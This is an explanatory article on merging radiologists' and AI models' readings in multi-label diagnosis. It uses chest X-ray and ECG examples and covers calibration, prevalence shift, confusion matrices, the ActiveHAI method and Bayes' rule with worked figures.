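# Combining clinician and AI judgements in multi-label medical diagnosis

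## Several diagnoses per patient and two judges

Combining clinician and AI judgements means using a clinician's reading and a trained model's reading of the same patient to reach one answer for each possible diagnosis. When only one disease is in question, there are just two opinions to reconcile. But a chest X-ray can show a broken rib, a collapsed lung and a tumour together, an electrocardiogram (ECG) can show more than one heart disorder, and a retinal scan can show several kinds of damage. The clinician and the model may agree about the rib and disagree about the tumour, so the method for combining their judgements has to settle each diagnosis separately.

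### One X-ray, four labels

*CentaurMD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for merging the two readings, illustrates the problem with one chest X-ray and four possible findings. These are a fracture, a pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), an airspace opacity (a pale patch where something other than air fills the lung), and a nodule or mass (a rounded spot that may be cancer). The model gives each finding a probability, and the radiologist gives each a yes or no. The radiologist's answers below are hypothetical.

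| Label | Model's probability | The same as odds | Radiologist (supposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.08 | about 1 to 12 | no |
| Pneumothorax | 0.06 | about 1 to 16 | no |
| Airspace opacity | 0.87 | about 7 to 1 | yes |
| Nodule or mass | 0.24 | about 1 to 3 | yes |

Each row is a label, a finding or diagnosis that a judge marks present or absent. The task is multi-label because a patient can have any number of the four, including none. The model's probabilities therefore need not add up to 1, as they would if it had to pick a single diagnosis from a list. Here they add up to 1.25.

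Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.24 gives odds of 0.24 / 0.76, which is about 0.32, or roughly 1 to 3. Odds are useful because new evidence multiplies them by a factor called the likelihood ratio. The model's 0.24 can be read as a probability only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 24% of the X-rays it scores at about 24% have a nodule or mass. An uncalibrated score can still rank patients from less to more likely to have one, but it can't be used as a probability in a calculation.

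With a cut-off of 0.5, the two judges agree on three labels and disagree on the fourth. Deciding which of them is right requires a reference standard, the answer that counts as true when the judges are scored. For these four labels, it comes from a Google project that Steiner and Shetty (2019) describe in *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels*. Three radiologists reviewed each test image and resolved their differences in an anonymous online discussion. According to *AI Improves Chest X-ray Interpretation* (2019), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), consensus rose from just over 41% after the first reading to almost 97% after the discussion.

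Other teams build the standard differently. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, counted a finding as present only if a CT scan confirmed it and radiologists also judged it visible on the X-ray. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) compares labels based on the image with labels based on the written report. It measures their agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.45 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 0.17 for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and 0.08 for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus). The same model outputs could therefore score well on atelectasis against one set of labels and poorly against the other.

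Once there is a standard, a confusion matrix counts how often a judge gives each answer for each true state. This one, for pneumothorax, holds the results of the commercial AI product that Basar and colleagues tested on 940 patients:

| | AI: present | AI: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax present (21 patients) | 19 | 2 |
| Pneumothorax absent (919 patients) | 21 | 898 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the judge calls positive, here 19 of 21, or 90%. Specificity is the share of disease-free cases that the judge calls negative, here 898 of 919, or 98%. Both figures are high, but more than half of the AI's 40 positive answers were false alarms because so few patients had the condition.

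### What each judge records

Clinicians usually record only a yes or a no, not how sure they were. Zhang and colleagues treat this missing information as one of the two main obstacles to combining the readings. Sharma, Long and colleagues (2026), in *CheXthought*, asked 501 radiologists and trainees in 71 countries to reason aloud over chest X-rays. They found hedging words such as "likely" or "cannot exclude" in 78.1% of the readings that mentioned pneumonia and 47.7% of those that mentioned pneumothorax. Reducing those readings to yes or no loses this uncertainty. Some studies keep a little of it. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, gave readers a third option, "hedge", for nodules and pneumothorax, but counted every hedge as a yes when they measured agreement.

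A model normally produces a number between 0 and 1 for each label, sometimes with an image marking the suspicious areas. The detection system in *Diagnostic performance with sensitivity/specificity optimized computer-aided detection to detect common abnormalities* draws heat maps with confidence scores from 0 to 1. Buyers don't always get these numbers. The product that Basar and colleagues tested gave them only yes-or-no answers at the manufacturer's cut-off of 0.50, so they could not check its calibration or try another cut-off. With such a product, the 0.24 and 0.06 in the example would both appear as "no".

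### How often the judges disagree

*CheXthought* also provides disagreement rates for each finding. For each image, Sharma and colleagues computed the proportion of readers who disagreed on whether a finding was present. They computed similar rates between humans and three AI models that take images and text (GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and MedGemma 1.5), and among the models.

| Finding | Human–human (%) | AI–human (%) | AI–AI (%) |
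|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 31.8 | 32.3 | 33.8 |
| No finding | 26.4 | 44.1 | 24.4 |
| Atelectasis | 30.8 | 38.4 | 52.9 |
| Pneumothorax | 37.6 | 34.0 | 20.9 |
| Pleural effusion | 29.8 | 42.5 | 45.8 |
| Lung opacity | 32.5 | 31.1 | 37.5 |
| Consolidation | 32.7 | 23.8 | 24.5 |
| Pneumonia | 32.6 | 20.0 | 28.1 |
| Edema (fluid in the lungs) | 35.1 | 28.5 | 33.1 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 29.1 | 27.9 | 37.4 |

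In the top row, a model differs from a radiologist about as often as two radiologists differ from each other, but this pattern doesn't hold in the rows below. On atelectasis, the models disagreed with one another far more than they disagreed with the radiologists. On pneumothorax, they agreed with one another more than the radiologists did. "No finding", the label for an X-ray with nothing wrong, is the most difficult case for using a second model as a check, because the models mostly agreed with one another but differed from the radiologists 44.1% of the time.

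The human–human column comes from 300 *CheXthought* images and the two AI columns from 604 images in other collections, so part of any gap between columns may reflect differences between the patients. Readers could open the original radiology report after about two minutes, and the median reading took 5.3 minutes, so the report probably led some of them towards the same answer. The rates in the AI columns are specific to these three models, and newer models will have their own.

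The table's 37.6% disagreement rate for pneumothorax also looks oddly high. On the much larger set of 22,712 images with several readers, Sharma and colleagues report a kappa of 0.92 for pneumothorax, their highest for any finding. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from chance. For a yes-or-no label, chance disagreement between two readers can't exceed 50%, so a kappa of 0.92 means that at most 4% of paired readings conflict. The most likely explanation is that the 37.6% rate leaves out the many images on which nobody saw a pneumothorax, though the 300 images may also have been harder. Either way, the table is better for comparing findings than for predicting how often a clinic will see a conflict.

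A builder learns more from disagreement rates split by the model's answer. *CheXthought* does not split them this way, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) does for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Radiologists answered no in 15.9% of the cases that the AI had marked positive, and yes in only 2.8% of those it had marked negative. Even for a single disease, an overall disagreement rate would not show this difference.

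### Why one overall level of trust is not enough

Rare labels alone make overall accuracy a poor basis for deciding which judge gets more say on every label, because a judge can be right almost every time on a rare label without detecting a single case. In the patients of Basar and colleagues, pleural effusion appeared in 21.0% and pneumothorax in 2.2%. A judge who always answered "no pneumothorax" would have been right in 97.8% of cases, while the AI, which found 19 of the 21 pneumothorax cases, was right in 97.6%. How common a label is also depends on the setting. All of these patients had needed a CT scan; in one month of routine X-rays, *Can Deep Learning Reliably Recognize Abnormality Patterns on Chest X-rays?* (2023) found pleural effusion in 9.4% and pneumothorax in 0.8%.

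Labels are also hard in different ways. Duggan and colleagues had six radiologists read each of 1,100 X-rays and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa. Alpha between individual readers was 0.51 for fractures, 0.44 for airspace opacity, 0.37 for pneumothorax and 0.18 for nodules. Fractures were a detection problem, since readers overlooked them but almost always accepted one that a colleague pointed out. Opacities were a classification problem, because everybody could see the patch but readers disagreed about what to call it. Nodules involved both problems, and readers also disagreed about whether a faint density was real at all. A lone "yes" therefore seems to deserve more weight for a fracture than for a nodule, whoever gives it.

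Then there is the matter of who reads which label better. Zhang and colleagues estimate the radiologists' sensitivity on the four example labels, and the product that Basar and colleagues tested covers nearly the same four:

| Label | Radiologists, Zhang and colleagues | AI product, Basar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 42% | 91% |
| Pneumothorax | 71% | 90% |
| Airspace opacity (for the AI, consolidation/opacity) | 83% | 77% |
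| Nodule or mass | 62% | 77% |

The two columns come from different patients and different reference standards, so the figures within a row can't be fairly compared. But the labels rank very differently in each column. Fracture is the radiologists' weakest label and the AI's strongest, while the radiologists did best on opacity, where the AI did comparatively badly. Steiner and Shetty report a similar pattern on shared images, where their model often caught findings that radiologists consistently missed, and vice versa.

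Clinicians also differ in accuracy. In one emergency-department comparison of chest X-ray readings, cited in the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, the AI working alone had a sensitivity of 64.4%, against 49.2% for emergency physicians and 83.9% for an expert radiologist. The same AI's reading should therefore override the emergency physicians' fairly often and the radiologist's seldom. A clinician's accuracy also depends on the case mix. The radiologists in the Google project caught about 79% of pneumothoraces in one image collection and 52% in the other. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) found differences between groups of patients as well. On atelectasis, radiologists did not beat the algorithms on average, but at least two of the radiologists did so on a sizeable minority of patients. A separate trust level for each label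 is therefore better than a single one for all labels, but it may still be too coarse.

Finally, labels occur together. Basar and colleagues counted 698 visible abnormalities in 441 patients. Shi, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *MEDebiaser* that cardiomegaly, consolidation and edema often appear on the same X-ray, and that a model trained on such images can confuse them. The overlap can also help. The model in *Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) raises or lowers its score for one label according to its scores for the others.

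In the four-label example, the 0.87 for opacity and the radiologist's "yes" for a nodule might well refer to the same pale patch. Duggan and colleagues found this confusion in six X-rays on which their first panel was split between opacity and nodule; discussion settled four as opacity and two as nodule. But the two can also be separate findings. One patient in the study by Basar and colleagues, a 58-year-old woman under surveillance for bladder cancer, had a consolidation in the right lung and a nodule in the left. The AI marked the consolidation but missed the nodule, so either accepting or rejecting its judgement on the whole X-ray would have been wrong about one of the two findings.

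### Three ways to put the judgements together

One option is fusion, which combines both judges' answers into a single score for each label. In its simplest form, the radiologist's yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and each judge gets a weight. With invented weights of 0.6 for the radiologist and 0.4 for the model, the nodule scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.24, or about 0.70, and passes a cut-off of 0.5. If the weights are swapped, it scores about 0.54, which is still a yes. With 0.3 for the radiologist and 0.7 for the model, it scores about 0.47 and the answer becomes no. The difficulty is justifying the weights for each label.

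Another option is deferral, in which a rule picks one judge and ignores the other. For the nodule, the final answer would be either the radiologist's "yes" or the model's 0.24, which the cut-off turns into a "no". Deferral can save work because a clinician need not read what the model handles alone, whereas fusion always needs both readings. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a system, LECODU, that combines deferral and joint decisions in one trained framework.

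In the third arrangement, the clinician sees the model's output and then decides, as radiologists did in the Collab-CXR experiment. Shi and colleagues call this AI-assisted decision-making and note that it is widely used in healthcare. The clinician combines the two judgements mentally instead of using a formula, so no one can inspect the weight given to each.

The choice affects what a hospital has to record. Fusion normally requires the clinician's answer from before they saw the model's output. If a radiologist changes "no nodule" to "nodule" after seeing a high score, and the software then merges that answer with the same score, the score counts twice.

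## Measuring how far to trust each judge on each diagnosis

The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 in the nodule example were guesses. To replace them with measurements, a hospital needs to know, for each label, what probability the model's score corresponds to and how often the clinician's yes or no is right. The model is easier to measure because it gives a number for every case, and a builder can run it on thousands of old X-rays without taking up any clinician's time.

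### Calibrating the model

Calibration needs a set of X-rays that have a reference standard and that played no part in training. The builder leaves the model as it is and fits a small function that turns its scores into probabilities. The two simplest functions work on the logit, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A score of 0.5 has a logit of 0, and the nodule's 0.24 has a logit of about −1.15. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) gives formulas that amount to these:

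- Temperature scaling: new logit = old logit / T
- Platt scaling: new logit = a × old logit + b

The builder chooses T, or a and b, to minimise the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the model's probability for the correct answer falls. For example, T = 2 would raise the nodule's probability from 0.24 to 0.36, while a = 0.8 and b = −0.5 would lower it to 0.19.

A temperature T above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5, which helps when a model's scores are too extreme in both directions. But no value of T moves a score of 0.5, so temperature scaling does little for a label whose scores are all too high. Platt scaling also adds a constant b to every logit, so it can lower all of that label's scores.

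Isotonic regression fits a step function that never falls as the score increases, without assuming a fixed formula. The height of each step is the observed frequency of the disease among the cases on it. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes the method as able to correct any distortion that preserves the order of the scores, but more prone to overfitting. For a rare label, a step can depend on one or two positive cases, so Platt scaling seems safer.

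Whichever function the builder chooses, it should have its own settings for each label. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026), a chest X-ray system with 14 labels, learns one temperature for all of them. A single temperature can't correct a model that is overconfident about opacities and underconfident about fractures. In *Integrating Unimodal and Vision-Language Representations in Latent Space*, Tran, Ngo and colleagues (2026) fitted Platt scaling separately for each of 14 labels, using 21,113 X-ray examinations that they had kept out of training. The rarest label appears in 1.2% of their data, so it would have about 250 positives, which is plenty for Platt scaling's two parameters.

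### Checking the calibration

The usual check is the expected calibration error. *AI-Assisted Multilabel Diagnosis of 12-Lead Electrocardiograms* (Tassaddiq, Albarakati and colleagues, 2026) computes it by sorting a label's predictions into ten equal-width bins, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1. For each bin, it takes the gap between the average prediction and the share of cases that had the disease. For example, if the predictions in a bin average 0.24 and 15% of its cases have a nodule, the gap is 0.09. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more cases.

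After Platt scaling, Tran and colleagues measured calibration errors of 0.014 or less on new cases. That is a good result for common labels, but it is weak evidence of good calibration on rare ones. For the label that applies to 1.2% of patients, a model that gave every patient a probability of zero would have a calibration error of only 0.012. A builder should therefore check calibration on each rare label separately, especially among the few cases with high scores.

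The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 or 0). It is a useful second check because it also penalises predictions that are calibrated but uninformative. The best model that Tran and colleagues tested scored 0.083. Predicting each label's overall frequency for every patient would score about 0.12 on their data, so the model's predictions added information.

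A model is also calibrated only to the reference standard used to fit it. Tran and colleagues counted findings marked "uncertain" as present, so their probability for pneumonia is the probability that it was marked "present" or "uncertain". This is presumably higher than the probability that the patient has pneumonia.

### When the disease becomes rarer or more common

*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (Kina and Petersen, 2026) explains that a calibrated model's average score for a label must equal the label's frequency in the cases used for fitting. At a hospital where the disease is much rarer, the model's scores will be too high, even if it still ranks patients well.

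Tassaddiq and colleagues trained an ECG model on the public PTB-XL collection, then tested it unchanged on recordings from Ningbo First Hospital in China.

| Label | Frequency, PTB-XL test set | Frequency, Ningbo | Calibration error, PTB-XL | Calibration error, Ningbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 44.6% | 39.5% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Myocardial infarction (heart attack) | 25.5% | 5.5% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
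| ST/T change (altered recovery phase of the heartbeat) | 24.1% | 42.7% | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Conduction disturbance | 23.0% | 29.4% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle) | 12.1% | 4.0% | 0.22 | 0.34 |

Calibration became much worse for the two labels that became much rarer. The model's ranking for infarction hardly changed, with its AUROC, the chance that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it, going from 0.924 to 0.918. A hospital that checked only the AUROC would have missed the problem. Training had also given positive cases extra weight, which tends to inflate scores, and the team did not recalibrate the model before either test. This may be why ST/T change, which became more common, lost so little calibration.

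Something besides disease frequency also changed. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) distinguishes label shift, in which a disease becomes rarer or more common but looks the same, from conditional shift, in which the disease itself looks different, for example on a different scanner. Pure label shift leaves sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off unchanged. For infarction, sensitivity rose from 74% to 91% and specificity fell from 91% to 76%, so the model gave higher scores in Ningbo to patients with and without the disease. The share of alarms that were correct fell from 75% to 18%, whereas rarity alone would have cut it to about 34%.

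For pure label shift there is a simple correction. The formula in Kina and Petersen amounts to multiplying the odds:

new odds = old odds × (odds of the disease at the new hospital / odds of the disease in the calibration data)

Suppose the nodule's 0.24 was calibrated where 10% of X-rays had a nodule, and the new hospital has 3%. Multiplying the old odds of 0.316 by 0.0309 / 0.111, or 0.28, gives new odds of 0.088, a probability of about 0.08. On the logit scale this correction adds a constant, as Platt scaling's b does. Temperature scaling has no such constant, and on its own it could not repair the damage in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). Its journal successor, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), tested 30 medical classification tasks and found that software can estimate the new frequencies reliably without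 newly annotated cases. If the disease also looks different at the new hospital, as seems to have happened in Ningbo, the correction isn't enough and the hospital needs some annotated cases of its own.

Frequencies also differ between groups of patients within a hospital. Many patients with a pneumothorax already have a chest drain, the tube that treats it, and models learn to use the tube as a sign of pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen trained classifiers on data in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain. One classifier was overconfident for patients with a drain and underconfident for patients without. Errors like these can cancel out when all patients are checked together. Patients without a drain also need the model most, since their pneumothorax may still be untreated.

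On test images that broke the pattern, a standard network had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing. Recalibrating the two groups separately to a common frequency raised this to 0.73, but lowered it from nearly 1 to 0.73 on images that fitted the pattern. The method also requires a record of which patients have a drain.

### Three ways to put a number on the clinician

The most direct way is to ask the clinician for the probability of each diagnosis. This takes time on every case, and with 14 labels the clinician has to give 14 probabilities per X-ray. In *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021) avoided this method because people find it slow and hard to rate their own confidence accurately.

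Clinicians' probabilities may also be too high. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* discusses a survey of 553 practitioners, who widely overestimated the probability of disease. The paper suggests that some may have raised their estimates because missing a disease is worse than a false alarm. If so, a system that later lowers its threshold for the same reason would account for the harm of a miss twice. A hospital that has enough clinicians' probabilities can recalibrate them as it would a model's. The Collab-CXR experiment collected such probabilities from radiologists.

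Clinicians should give their confidence before they see the model's output. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms and then read them again with AI output. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, usually upwards, while the category they assigned changed in only 9.7%. No group reread the mammograms without AI, so the second look may itself have raised confidence. Either way, the second confidence rating no longer describes the resident's independent judgement.

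Another way is to count past answers. For each label, the hospital fills in a two-by-two confusion matrix like the one for pneumothorax in the previous section, and reads off the clinician's sensitivity and specificity. This adds nothing to the work on new cases. The cost comes earlier, because the clinician must have read enough cases without the model, and those cases need a reference standard. Each clinician needs a separate matrix for each label. One matrix for all combinations of 14 labels would have 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible true states, most of which no hospital would ever see. (CentaurMD has its own multi-label version.)

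Kerrigan and colleagues also show how to estimate the matrix without a reference standard. Their algorithm alternates between estimating the true answers from both judges' answers and updating the matrix from those estimates. But when both judges make the same mistake, the algorithm will probably treat it as correct.

The third way is to train a model to predict when this clinician is right, using both the image and the clinician's answer. Such a model can learn that a radiologist's "no fracture" is reliable for the collarbone but less reliable for the lower ribs. It needs the same kind of past readings as the confusion matrix, and access to the diagnostic model's internal features, which a vendor may not provide. When trained on few readings, it can learn chance patterns, which are harder to spot than a strange number in a two-by-two table. It also becomes outdated as the clinician gains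 experience.

### Average reliability and confidence in this case

A confusion matrix gives every "yes" on a label the same weight, whether the radiologist was certain or nearly guessing, which can discard a lot of information. In *Distinguishing benign and malignant myxoid soft tissue tumors*, two radiologists judged MRI scans and rated their confidence. They were right in 74 of 100 readings overall, but their accuracy was 96% (25 of 26) when they felt confident and 66% (49 of 74) when they did not. Treating every answer as 74% reliable would undervalue the confident readings and overvalue the rest.

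A clinician's confidence in a case can also show when to turn to the model. When radiologists also had images taken after a contrast injection, they were unsure in 51 readings and got 31 of them right. The model got 39 right for the same patients, though the difference could be due to chance.

A yes-or-no table can leave out the same information even when the clinician has supplied it. The radiologist in *AI calls the bluff* sorted breast lesions into benign and malignant with a sensitivity of about 71% and a specificity of about 60%. The radiologist was most confident when correctly calling a lesion malignant and least confident when calling a benign one malignant. A table that records both calls only as "malignant" loses this difference in confidence.

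But stated confidence isn't always informative. In *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, average confidence on a ten-point scale stayed between 6.1 and 7.2 over seven cases, while the share of correct answers ranged from 35% to 70%. A hospital should therefore test whether confidence predicts accuracy on a label before using confidence for that label. If it does, the simplest approach is to keep separate confusion matrices for confident and unconfident answers. However, this leaves less data for estimating each matrix, which is a problem for rare labels because they have few cases to begin with.

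### Fifteen positive cases

Suppose a radiologist has read 500 X-rays with a reference standard, and only 15 of them (3%) are positive for a given diagnosis. If the radiologist found 12 of the 15, the estimated sensitivity is 0.80, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.93. The specificity estimate is much more certain because it uses the other 485 X-rays. If the radiologist correctly cleared 461 of them, it is 0.95, with an interval of 0.93 to 0.97.

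This uncertainty matters most when the radiologist says no, because 500 readings are too few to show whether a "no" is weak or strong evidence. A "no" divides the odds of disease by the ratio of specificity to miss rate. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, that ratio is 0.95 / 0.20, or nearly 5. At the low end of the sensitivity interval, a "no" only halves the odds, and at the high end it divides them by about 14.

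Estimating sensitivity to within 5 percentage points would take about 250 positives, or more than 8,000 ordinary readings. A hospital can reduce the number of readings by including more X-rays with the disease, although radiologists who notice may start to report it more often.

Smoothing is cheaper. It starts from a reasonable guess and lets the data move it, as if the radiologist had already read a few imaginary cases. Statisticians call the starting guess a Dirichlet prior, or a beta prior when there are only two possible answers. Say that radiologists in general find 70% of cases with this label, and that the hospital gives this guess the weight of ten cases, seven found and three missed. The estimate becomes:

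(12 + 7) / (15 + 10) = 0.76

The 95% interval narrows to about 0.58 to 0.90. The benefit is larger when there are fewer cases:

| Found / positives | Raw sensitivity | Smoothed sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 / 3 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 11 / 15 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 12 / 15 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 240 / 300 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

In the top row, the raw estimate implies that the radiologist never misses the disease, so a "no" would rule it out completely, whatever the model's score. Smoothing prevents this. In the middle rows, one extra miss moves the raw estimate by almost 7 points and the smoothed one by 4. With 300 positives, the guess hardly changes the estimate.

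The narrower interval is only as reliable as the guess behind it, and giving that guess the weight of ten cases is also a choice. Kerrigan and colleagues based their guess on the model's accuracy in training, which required no extra human answers. That worked for their everyday photographs, where the classes were about equally common. It would be a poor guess for a rare finding, where accuracy can be high even when sensitivity is very low. The average sensitivity of other radiologists on the same label is a better starting guess.

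They also report that about ten labelled images were enough to fit their method, helped by a similar prior on the temperature, which assumed that the model was overconfident. That number doesn't apply to rare findings either, because if a label applies to 3% of X-rays, ten chosen at random have a 74% chance of including no case of it.

### ActiveHAI: getting more from a few answers

*ActiveHAI* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, 2025) presents a method for learning a doctor's reliability from very few answers. The method trains a model to judge the doctor and carefully selects which cases to show the doctor. It assumes a fixed diagnostic model and a stock of cases whose true diagnosis is known.

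The part that judges the doctor is called the evaluator. It works in these steps:

1. The diagnostic model's own layers turn the case into a list of numbers (its features).
2. A small trained layer turns the doctor's answer into a list of the same length.
3. The evaluator adds the two lists and passes the sum through another trained layer, which produces a probability for each possible diagnosis.
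4. The system multiplies these probabilities by the diagnostic model's and rescales them to sum to 1 (the product rule).

In the paper's example, the doctor calls a lesion an adenoma, while the diagnostic model gives 0.63 to "serrated" and 0.31 to "adenoma". The evaluator turns the doctor's answer into 0.66 for adenoma and 0.21 for serrated. Combining the two gives 0.59 for adenoma, slightly favouring the doctor's answer. Training adjusts the evaluator to make the combined answer as accurate as possible, so the evaluator's output is not necessarily a calibrated probability that the doctor is right. A hospital shouldn't use it as one without checking.

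The system starts with two random cases per diagnosis. In each later round, it draws 100 unread cases per diagnosis and assumes that the doctor would answer each correctly. The evaluator gives a probability p to the true diagnosis, and the system ranks the cases by how far p is from 0.5. It picks one at random from a window of five near the middle of the ranking, asks the doctor about it, and retrains the evaluator. This is meant to avoid untypical cases at either end of the ranking, where the evaluator's prediction is very certain or very uncertain. In tests, accuracy was highest when the window started between the 40th and 70th of the 100 cases, and it fell as the window got wider.

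Zhao and colleagues used three datasets. MZ-10 has consultation records for ten childhood diseases but no doctors' answers, so they simulated three doctors with average accuracies of about 65%, 70% and 75%. DR-5 has retinal images in five grades of diabetic eye disease, read by a real ophthalmologist. Chaoyang-3 has colon tissue slides in three categories, read by a real pathologist. They left out a fourth category, adenocarcinoma, because the pathologist was almost always right about it.

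The table shows accuracy in percent with eight answers per diagnosis and with all available answers. The comparison method uses a plain confusion matrix.

| Dataset | Doctor alone | Model alone | Confusion matrix, 8 | ActiveHAI, 8 | Confusion matrix, all | ActiveHAI, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MZ-10, weakest doctor | 65.8 | 68.8 | 76.9 | 81.9 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| MZ-10, middle doctor | 70.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 83.8 | 86.3 | 85.6 |
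| MZ-10, best doctor | 75.7 | 68.8 | 82.8 | 86.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 |
| DR-5 | 51.8 | 48.9 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 62.6 | 62.4 |
| Chaoyang-3 | 64.7 | 68.3 | 73.0 | 74.3 | 76.0 | 77.1 |

The paper's headline figure is 97.2% relative accuracy with eight answers per diagnosis. This matches the average, over the five rows, of ActiveHAI's accuracy with eight answers divided by its accuracy with all of them. The accuracy itself was between 60% and 86%, so 97.2% is not the share of diagnoses that were right.

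ActiveHAI beats the confusion matrix by 3 to 5 points with the simulated doctors, but by only 1.3 to 1.6 points with the real ones, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The simulated doctors had a set accuracy for each disease, so their errors apparently followed no pattern across patients. Real doctors' errors do, so the two smaller gains are the better guide. By this stage, choosing the eight cases per diagnosis at random lowered accuracy by only 0.2 to 1.3 points. When all the answers were available, the plain confusion matrix did slightly better on MZ-10 and DR-5, so a hospital with many past readings may not need an evaluator.

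ActiveHAI also assigns each case exactly one diagnosis, because its probabilities for the possible diagnoses must sum to 1. It therefore can't represent an X-ray that shows both an opacity and a nodule. To handle several labels, the evaluator would have to take the doctor's yes or no on every label as input and output a separate probability for each. The multiplication and rescaling would then apply to the probabilities of "present" and "absent" within each label, and training would sum the errors over all labels.

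The choice of cases would be harder to adapt. "Eight per diagnosis" would become eight X-rays with each finding and eight without it. X-rays without a given finding would be easy to get, since every X-ray lacks most findings. Getting eight with each of 14 findings would take up to 112 X-rays, or fewer if the builder picked patients with several findings. But an X-ray in the middle of the ranking for nodules may be at the very end for fractures, so the system would need a rule for weighing one label against another when choosing X-rays. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

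## Combining the two with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule can combine the model's and clinician's judgements using only a calibrated probability from the model and a confusion matrix for the clinician. It starts with the model's probability for a label and raises or lowers it according to the clinician's answer. The change is larger when the clinician is more reliable on that label.

### The rule for one label

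In its exact form, the rule is:

combined odds = model's odds × P(answer | disease, score) / P(answer | no disease, score)

P(answer | disease, score) is the chance that the clinician gives this answer when the disease is present and the model has given this score. To use the rule in this form, a hospital would need the clinician's error rates at every possible score, which takes far more data than it is likely to have. The usual shortcut is to assume conditional independence: among patients with the same true state, the clinician's errors are unrelated to the model's. The score then drops out of the fraction. What remains is the likelihood ratio of the clinician's answer, which comes straight from the confusion matrix:

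- after a yes: sensitivity / (1 − specificity)
- after a no: (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

Kerrigan and colleagues published the rule in 2021 for tasks with one right answer out of several categories. They multiply the model's calibrated probability for each category by the chance that the human would give the answer they gave if that category were correct, then rescale the results to sum to 1. With only two categories, "present" and "absent", this is the same as the odds rule, so a hospital with a multi-label task can run it once per label.

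### Two disagreements

In the four-label example, the radiologist agreed with the model about pneumothorax and opacity. Suppose instead that the radiologist disagrees on both.

The model gives pneumothorax a probability of 0.06, or odds of 0.064, and the radiologist says it is present. With the sensitivity of 0.71 that Zhang and colleagues estimate in *CentaurMD* and an assumed specificity of 0.98, the likelihood ratio is 0.71 / 0.02, or 35.5. Multiplying the model's odds by this ratio gives combined odds of 2.27, a probability of 0.69.

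For airspace opacity, the model's probability of 0.87 gives odds of 6.7, and the radiologist says no. With a sensitivity of 0.83 and an assumed specificity of 0.90, the likelihood ratio is 0.17 / 0.90, or 0.19. The combined odds are 1.26, a probability of 0.56. With a cut-off of 0.5, the combined result therefore matches the radiologist's answer on pneumothorax and the model's on opacity.

The next table gives the result for a yes and for a no on each of the four labels, along with a plain average that counts a yes as 1 and a no as 0. All the specificities are assumptions.

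| Label | Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bayes, yes | Bayes, no | Average, yes | Average, no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.04 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Nodule or mass | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.62 | 0.12 |

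With a cut-off of 0.5, the plain average always gives the clinician's decision, because a "yes" brings it to at least 0.5 and a "no" to at most 0.5. The average also does not account for how accurate the clinician is. Under Bayes' rule, a "no" on fracture only lowers the model's probability from 0.08 to 0.05, because these radiologists miss more than half of all fractures. A "no" on pneumothorax cuts the probability by about two thirds.

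The radiologist's "yes" for a nodule, the one real disagreement in the original example, now gives a probability of 0.66. This result depends on the assumed specificity and would fall under 0.5 if the specificity were below about 0.80. Pneumothorax is even more sensitive to this assumption. With a specificity of 0.95 instead of 0.98, the result drops from 0.69 to 0.48, and with 0.99 it rises to 0.82. For a rare label, specificity is easier to estimate than sensitivity.

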